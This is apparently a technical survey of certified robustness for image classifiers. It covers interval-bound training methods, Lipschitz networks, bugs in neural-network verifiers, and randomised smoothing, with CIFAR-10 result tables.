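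Unlike IBP, the triangle preserves the connection between a neuron's output and its input, so copies of the same quantity can cancel. It can still be too loose. Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the score

$$s = 0.6 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5),$$

where a positive score means "cat". The lowest true score is 0.1, at $x = 0.5$, so the answer is always "cat". IBP assumes that the first ReLU can be 1 while the second is 0, and gets a lower bound of −0.4. The triangles give −0.15, which is closer but still no proof.

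Because −0.15 is the exact solution of the relaxed problem, no other calculation with the same triangles would give a better bound. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. It applies to any method that relaxes ReLUs one at a time, however much computation it uses.

Verifiers overcome the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. If $x$ is negative, both ReLUs are off and the score is 0.6. If $x$ is positive, the first ReLU equals $x$ exactly, and the triangle for the second gives a lowest score of 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, so the label is proven. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, finds the exact answer if it runs long enough, but large networks usually have too many undecided ReLUs for it to finish.

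### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds did not reliably produce better networks. CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, computes the ranges inside the network with IBP and uses a linear relaxation only for the final output, which tightens the final bounds with moderate extra computation. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained networks with both methods under the same conditions and checked them with the same branch-and-bound verifier. CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy than IBP at 2/255 (57.11% compared with 55.99%) but lower certified accuracy at 8/255 (32.59% compared with 35.28%).

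According to Mao and colleagues, Jovanović and colleagues attributed this paradox in 2022 to losses that jump and react too strongly to small changes in the weights. A common linear relaxation shows how jumps arise. For the lower limit of an undecided ReLU, it uses the line $y = z$ if the positive part of the input range is longer and $y = 0$ if the negative part is longer. The lowest point of the line is −1 for a range of [−1, 1.01] but 0 for a range of [−1.01, 1]. A tiny change in the weights can thus move the bound by 1, and the gradient does not capture this jump. IBP's bounds are looser but change continuously.

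Training with IBP is also faster. On a small digit-recognition network, one pass through the training data took Gowal and colleagues 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with Mądry's method and two minutes with the relaxation by Wong and Kolter's team. Gowal's team could not train its largest network with the relaxation. With IBP, it had time to try many more training settings.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

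Adversarial training with PGD underestimates the worst-case loss, whereas IBP training overestimates it. A network trained with IBP therefore has to be robust even to combinations of activations that no image can produce. Newer methods train on loss estimates between the two.

SABR, from 2023, first runs an attack, then applies IBP only to a small box containing the result, within the allowed region. Suppose a pixel value of 120 can range from 112 to 128, the attack moves it to 128, and the box is a tenth as wide as the full range. SABR then uses the range from 126.4 to 128. Much less error accumulates by the last layer because the starting ranges are narrow.

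TAPS instead uses IBP for the network's first layers and PGD for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS combines this with SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP, from 2024, is the simplest of the group. It adds the two losses together with a weight τ:

$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the trained network on the full perturbation budget.

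Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, a network of the same design trained only against attacks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains a student called CC-Dist to reproduce the teacher's internal features under attack. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use only the teacher's final probabilities. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

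$$L = (1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The student is trained to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 80%, the student's loss is lowest at 80%, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the correct label rises.

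On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values of the weight α between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering α kept raising accuracy on clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once IBP had too little influence to keep the network easy to verify.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

Another family of methods uses 1-Lipschitz networks, which here means that no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. With a budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, the correct logit can fall and a wrong one can rise by at most 0.0314 each, so an image is safe whenever the correct label leads by more than 0.0627. Proving this for an image takes one ordinary run of the network, without computing ranges layer by layer.

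ℓ∞-distance networks get this property from their neurons. Each neuron compares its inputs with stored values and outputs the largest difference, plus a constant. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.2 and the stored values 0.1 and 0.4, the differences are 0.4 and 0.2, so the output is 0.4 before the constant. Changing both inputs by up to 0.03 can move the output by at most 0.03. Stacking layers does not weaken the guarantee, because each layer passes on a change no larger than the one it received.

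A neuron that responds only to the largest difference ignores most of its inputs. Each neuron in SortNet, the strongest network of this family, shifts its inputs, sorts their absolute values, and adds them up using weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. This keeps the guarantee but lets smaller values contribute.

### Clean and certified accuracy

Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The IBP row uses an improved 2021 version with better starting weights and extra terms to stabilise training. The CTBench columns give the results Mao and colleagues obtained by retraining the methods in their common program. The figures for SortNet come from Melis and colleagues, and those for CC-Dist are averages over six runs.

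| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, CTBench | 8/255, published | 8/255, CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
| STAPS | 79.76 / 62.98 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 52.82 / 34.65 | 51.49 / 35.11 |
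| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | — | 54.84 / 40.39 | — |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 81.59 / 64.43 | — | 55.18 / 35.05 | — |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.21 / 65.08 | — | 53.69 / 35.84 | — |

Mao and colleagues raised most of the certified accuracies by correcting faults in earlier programs and settings, without inventing a new training method. Earlier programs had handled batch normalisation badly. This step rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread, and some programs used one set of statistics to prepare the attack and another to compute the ordinary loss, as if these were two different networks. Many published settings also let the network overfit. The corrections helped old methods as well as new ones.

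At 2/255, the newer methods are still clearly better than IBP. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher than IBP's in CTBench, compared with 10.4 points higher in the published results. At 8/255, the difference falls from 0.47 points in the published results to 0.13 in CTBench, or 13 test images, which is too small to separate the two methods. When De Palma trained CC-Dist six times at 8/255, the 95% confidence interval for its average certified accuracy was ±0.50 points.

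The 2026 results need the same caution. Melis and colleagues quote 35.52% for CC-Dist at 8/255, which appears to come from the first of De Palma's six runs. The average of those runs was 35.05%. They report 35.84% for their own AD-CERT in one comparison and 35.60% in another. In a direct test at 2/255, they report 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist, but De Palma's runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.43%. Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with a different teacher, which they name as the main difference from De Palma's setup, and they say more tuning might bring its score closer to the published one.

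AD-CERT probably has the best certified accuracy of any ReLU network at 2/255, by a small margin. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks has risen by less than a point since 2021 and by less than four points since the first IBP paper. SortNet is well ahead of all ReLU networks at 8/255 but about eight points behind AD-CERT at 2/255, probably because its guarantee restricts the network too much when perturbations are small enough for other methods to work well.

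### The distance to the record under attack

RobustBench ranks networks by attacks, and its best entry keeps 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. The best certified accuracy in the table is 40.39%. These figures come from very different networks, so a network of the certified kind that had only adversarial training is a useful third point of comparison:

| Network, at 8/255 | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
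|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% | — |
| 7-layer network, adversarial training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 7-layer network, MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| 7-layer network, AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The second row is De Palma's teacher network for CC-Dist. The verifier had up to ten minutes for each of the first 500 test images and certified none. The network is probably robust on many of them, since AutoAttack failed on about 42% of the full test set, but it has too many undecided ReLUs for the verifier to prove it.

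The MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.41%, the share of test images proved robust, and 36.02%, the share that withstand attack. A perfect verifier could therefore certify at most 61 more images, so a better proof method would hardly raise the score of the certified networks. To score higher, they would have to become more robust, while adversarially trained networks would have to become easier to verify.

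The teacher's accuracy under attack is only about six points higher than the certified accuracy of the best students. The remaining 32 points between the teacher and the record come from larger networks, generated images and better training. Researchers have not been able to reproduce these gains in certified ReLU networks, partly because IBP's error grows exponentially with the number of layers. Mao and colleagues mention work that makes such networks wider instead of deeper. Generated images also help 1-Lipschitz networks, according to De Palma, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to certified training as a whole.

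The loss of clean accuracy is even larger. The 7-layer network classifies 91.27% of clean images correctly with ordinary training, but only 53.69% with AD-CERT. The certified network therefore makes more errors on unaltered images than the record network makes on attacked ones. This error rate rules it out for most uses, even with a certificate.

To find the cause, Mao and colleagues compared the width of IBP's ranges with that of nearly optimal ones. At 2/255, the best networks had IBP ranges far wider than necessary. Training had constrained the ranges only lightly, and certification relied mostly on the verifier run afterwards. Networks trained for 8/255 had much tighter ranges, and loosening the constraint did not reliably help. This fits the table, where mixing attacks with bounds brings a large gain at the small budget and almost none at the large one.

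IBP keeps its ranges tight partly by switching neurons off, since a ReLU that is always off adds no uncertainty. But such a neuron also contributes nothing to the classification. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active at the larger budget.

Some images also seem to be difficult for every method. Mao and colleagues trained digit classifiers in six ways for a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. For 452 of the 10,000 test images, none of the six classifiers had a certificate. If the six had failed independently, there should have been almost no such images.

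De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at 8/255. SortNet's lead supports this, as does the finding that teachers improved certified accuracy at 2/255 but barely did at 8/255. This is still a conjecture, because nearly all these tests used one 7-layer design and CIFAR-10's own training images. The limit could come from that design and that amount of data rather than from ReLU networks in general.

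### When a proof is wrong

The certificates described here are meant to be certain, unlike those from randomised smoothing, which have a small chance of error by design. But a bug in the program that computes them can make them wrong even if the mathematics is right.

Rounding is one source of error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so a computer stores 1.00000003 as 1. Suppose the lower bound on the correct label's lead is

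$$1 - 1.00000003 + 0.00000001.$$

The exact bound is −0.00000002, which doesn't prove that the image is safe, but because of rounding the computer gets +0.00000001 and reports that it is. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up removes the problem but makes the verifier slower. Errors this small affect only images whose bound is almost exactly zero, but someone looking for a false certificate could search for such images.

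Programming mistakes can do far more damage, and they are hard to notice because a verifier's proof can be invalid even when no attack finds a counterexample. In the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, a verifier called Marabou reported solving every problem in a set built on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. No competitor could refute any of these results, but the organisers later found the proofs to be invalid because of problems with an outside solver that Marabou had used.

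Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tackled this by building networks for which they already knew the right answer. They planted counterexamples as follows:

1. They took a small random image with a label, chose an altered version near the limit of the budget, and gave it a different label.
2. They trained a network to give the wrong label at that one point, by a narrow margin, and the right label on all images that PGD could find nearby.
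3. They discarded every planted image that AutoAttack or a very long PGD attack could find. The PGD attack had 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each.

The second step is difficult because its two goals conflict. Training the network to resist a new attack tended to make it vulnerable to earlier ones again. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained it on the attacks from the most recent 300 passes through the data. In the two networks they examined, the planted images lay on average less than 0.001 from the boundary between the labels, on a scale from −1 to 1. The region where the network gave the wrong answer was very small, and following gradients didn't lead to it.

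Hiding the counterexamples matters because verifiers usually try a quick attack first. If the attack succeeds, the verifier correctly reports that the image isn't robust, without attempting a proof. When the counterexample is hidden, the attack fails and the verifier has to attempt a proof. It may run out of time, which is not an error, but if it reports a proof, that proof must be wrong. Anyone can check this by running the network on the counterexample. Zhou and colleagues also included problems without planted counterexamples, so a developer could not pass by having the verifier reject everything.

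The final set had 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. It exposed false proofs in three established verifiers:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Convolutional with average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT | Convolutional with average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Convolutional with tanh units | 10 of 18 |

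The errors in the first two rows have the same cause. Average pooling slides a small window across the values and takes the average at each position. Both verifiers relied on a software package that treated every window as if it moved by its own width. When a window moves by less, its positions overlap, and the package computed bounds that did not hold for the real network, without giving a warning. The package's developers used the test cases to fix the fault. Marabou's developers suspect that its error comes from the connection to an outside solver, but they have not found the exact cause.

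The first of these faults is a reason for some caution about the CIFAR-10 figures, because Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to certify AD-CERT. Plain convolutional ReLU networks are closer to the CIFAR-10 ones, and none of the 106 counterexamples hidden in them led to a false proof, which is moderately reassuring. However, the test images had at most 75 values, and a verifier that ran out of time after 100 seconds passed the test whether or not its proof procedure was sound.

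VNN-COMP has since adopted the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that year's version had a counterexample, so a verifier that claimed a proof probably had a bug. Telling the competitors this weakens the test, since a verifier that never claims a proof would pass. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes only some of the problems as having hidden counterexamples. The 2026 version also includes a residual network, the type of design used by nearly all the leading CIFAR-10 models.

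## Certified accuracy from random noise

Proofs based on interval bounds have so far not worked for the largest and most accurate networks. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because its proof uses only the classifier's outputs. It adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can change it.

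The guarantee is for a different kind of budget. The ℓ2 norm measures the size of a change as a whole:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_{3072}^2}.$$

With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half the brightness range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each.

### The certified radius

Let $f$ be any classifier and η random noise that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

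$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this label has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, then $g$ gives the same label to every altered image within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.641.

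To see why this holds, suppose $f$ answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" for the rest. In the worst case, the "dog" copies all lie farthest out in the direction the attacker pushes the image. A flat boundary then separates the two labels, 1.28 standard deviations from the original. A change of size 0.4 moves the copies 0.8 standard deviations towards that boundary, and $f$ still answers "cat" for 68% of them. A change of size 0.641 produces a tie. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, shows that "cat" does at least as well in every other arrangement.

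A classifier with this flat boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from σ and $p$ alone. Earlier proofs for smoothing gave smaller radii. According to *Position* (2025), certificates based on this kind of worst case have performed best.

### Sampling and abstention

No one can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on its probability. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains, and the image doesn't count towards certified accuracy.

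If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.632, only slightly below the ideal 0.641. With 90 out of 100, the bound would be 0.775 and the radius 0.38. Even if all 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, so larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

Over 10,000 test images, a 0.1% error rate would produce at most ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 points of certified accuracy.

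A more practical weakness is that the theorem describes the label that would win a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. A real system uses a limited number, and an attacker who stays inside the radius can push the vote close to a tie. The system may then often decline to give a label, though it will rarely give a wrong one.

### Choosing the noise level

Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on images with added noise, once for each of four noise levels. They certified the full CIFAR-10 test set. The column for radius 0 gives clean accuracy.

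| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros appear because a vote of this size cannot certify a radius above 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25 that limit is 0.95, so a radius of 1.0 is out of reach. At σ = 1.00 the noise's standard deviation equals the whole brightness range, and clean accuracy falls below one half.

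### Attacking the vote during training

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) kept the theorem and improved the network by combining smoothing with adversarial training. Adversarial training gives no guarantee by itself, but the certificate is still valid because it comes from the noisy vote.

The training attack has to target the vote rather than the individual copies. Suppose there are two labels and two noisy copies, and the attacker can choose between two changes. The first leaves the true label with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 on the two copies, and the second leaves it with 0.4 on both. If the attack averages the losses of the copies, the first change has the higher loss (2.36 against 0.92), although one copy still votes for the true label. Cohen's team had tried this method and found it ineffective. Salman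 and colleagues average the probabilities before computing the loss. The second change, which turns both votes, then has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.79).

This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Pre-training on ImageNet, or adding the photographs Carmon's team had selected, raised it further to between 62% and 63%.

### A ready-made denoiser

Another way to handle the noise is to remove it before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) did this with a public diffusion model and an ordinary image classifier, neither trained for robustness. DiffPure uses much the same components, but this method comes with a proof of robustness. The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier together as $f$, so it holds even if an attacker can manipulate the denoiser.

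The diffusion model runs only once on each noisy copy and outputs an estimate of the clean image. Running it in many small steps, as image generators do, gives sharper images but less accurate classification. This is because each step introduces new noise, and the model adds details that were not in the original.

Earlier denoisers for smoothing were trained to remove one fixed amount of noise. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models to test whether this mattered. Training on other noise levels as well evidently helps. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the images when they were cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% when the denoiser was trained on the full range.

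The table shows certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, using the best noise level for that radius. For Salman's networks with extra images, the figures also use the best of three training variants.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Salman and colleagues | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| Salman and colleagues, extra images | 81% | 63% | 52% | 40% |
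| Carlini and colleagues, ready-made models | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, fine-tuned, CIFAR-10 images only | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |

Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 0.5. In the table, they have the best result at 0.5, but Salman's best network is ahead at 0.25. Carlini's comparison lists that network at only 74.9%, probably because it omits the lowest noise level Salman's team used, 0.12. The denoiser has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy. At σ = 0.25, the fine-tuned classifier reaches 91.2%, compared with 77% for Cohen's network.

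At larger radii the denoiser does worse than other methods, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that it adds details that weren't in the original when an image is very noisy. A newer method that removes noise in several steps, without adding any back, might help. At σ = 1.0 it raised the WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%. However, it runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, and Carlini and colleagues did not compute certificates with it.

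Later work has tried to fix particular weaknesses. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the difference between denoised images and the images the classifier learned from. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level σ vary between images, which takes some care because the theorem assumes that σ stays the same when the attacker alters the image.

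### A hundred thousand passes per image

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Cohen's team 15 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. Carlini's larger models process 825 noisy copies per second on a faster processor. At that speed, certifying one image at a single noise level takes two minutes, and certifying the whole test set takes two weeks.

A system that needs only a label can use fewer copies. On ImageNet, Cohen's program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Even with 100 copies, each prediction takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary one, which is hard to justify for most uses.

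*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times the certification speed. The method estimates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around each image. Because networks are not linear, I would want an independent check that the certificates remain valid.

### Lipschitz networks as a rival

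1-Lipschitz networks need no sampling. In the ℓ2 versions, a change of size $r$ in the image moves the logit vector by at most $r$. The correct label's lead over any other can then shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$, which happens when one logit falls and the other rises by equal amounts. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes certificates of this kind, which depend only on the lead and the network's Lipschitz constant. If "cat" leads the next label by 0.7, the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495.

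Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that these networks, like the ℓ∞ versions, need only one pass per certificate. But they require a restriction on every layer, whereas smoothing doesn't restrict the network and gets a similar property from the noise. For a smoothed classifier, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change by at most $1/\sigma$ for each unit of change in the image.

The restriction long kept Lipschitz networks small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build one from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and keep the matrices orthogonal after every training update. They report state-of-the-art clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and scale the design to between one and two billion weights on ImageNet. Certified accuracy there at a radius of 1 was up to 8 points higher than for earlier Lipschitz networks.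 That comparison doesn't include smoothing, so it doesn't show which approach is more accurate on large photographs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes both approaches as the state of the art for ℓ2.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Dividing an ℓ2 certified radius by √3,072, or about 55.4, gives a valid radius in the ℓ∞ norm used on RobustBench. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets each of the image's 3,072 values change by at most ε, so the largest change it allows has an ℓ2 size of √3,072 × ε.

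The image with σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9 has an ℓ2 radius of 0.641, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0116, or about 2.9/255. It is certified at 2/255 but not at 8/255, which needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. To reach that radius with the same noise, $f$ would have to classify about 99.97% of the noisy copies correctly.

At 2/255 the conversion works surprisingly well. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the test images with 86.2% clean accuracy, while AD-CERT, from 2026, uses interval bounds to certify 65.08% with 79.21% clean accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because Salman's team picked its best network from a group that included some trained with extra images.

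At 8/255 the order reverses, and SortNet leads by certifying 40.39% of the images directly. Salman's networks certify 24%, or 25% with extra training images, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which is large enough to cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255.

### Would another kind of noise do better?

Normally distributed noise suits ℓ2, so researchers looked for noise that suits ℓ∞. Three papers from 2020 found that other distributions offer little improvement for ℓ∞ in high dimensions.

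Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each pixel value from any symmetric, continuous distribution. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two leading labels and $d$ is the number of pixel values, the largest ℓ∞ radius that anyone can certify from them is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

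For σ = 0.5, $p_1$ = 0.9 and $p_2$ = 0.1, this is about 5.1/255, compared with 2.9/255 for normal noise. Even the best possible replacement for normal noise therefore could not certify this image at 8/255.

The reason is that the sum of thousands of independent noise values is close to normally distributed, whatever distribution each value has. As with DiffPure, an attacker who changes every value by 8 can move the sum much further than the noise does, by about 24,600 compared with 7,100 for noise with σ = 0.5. A classifier that depends on this sum would change its output, and the proof has to cover such classifiers.

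*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to noise that need not be independent between pixels. It showed that to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible classifier, the noise variance must grow in proportion to $d$ for at least 99% of pixel values. The paper concludes that dividing the ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost the best smoothing can do. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) similarly showed that for large $d$, label frequencies alone cannot give useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ budgets of the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ or more.

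Larger images need not have a smaller certified ℓ∞ radius, however, because they also tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that a classifier that first averages each two-by-two block of pixels can use twice the noise, and certify twice the ℓ2 radius, of one that takes the smaller image directly. The larger image has four times as many values, so $\sqrt{d}$ also doubles and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

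The three results also apply only to proofs that treat the classifier as a black box. A proof that used knowledge of the network's structure could rule out the worst-case classifier and certify a larger radius, but it would no longer work for every network.
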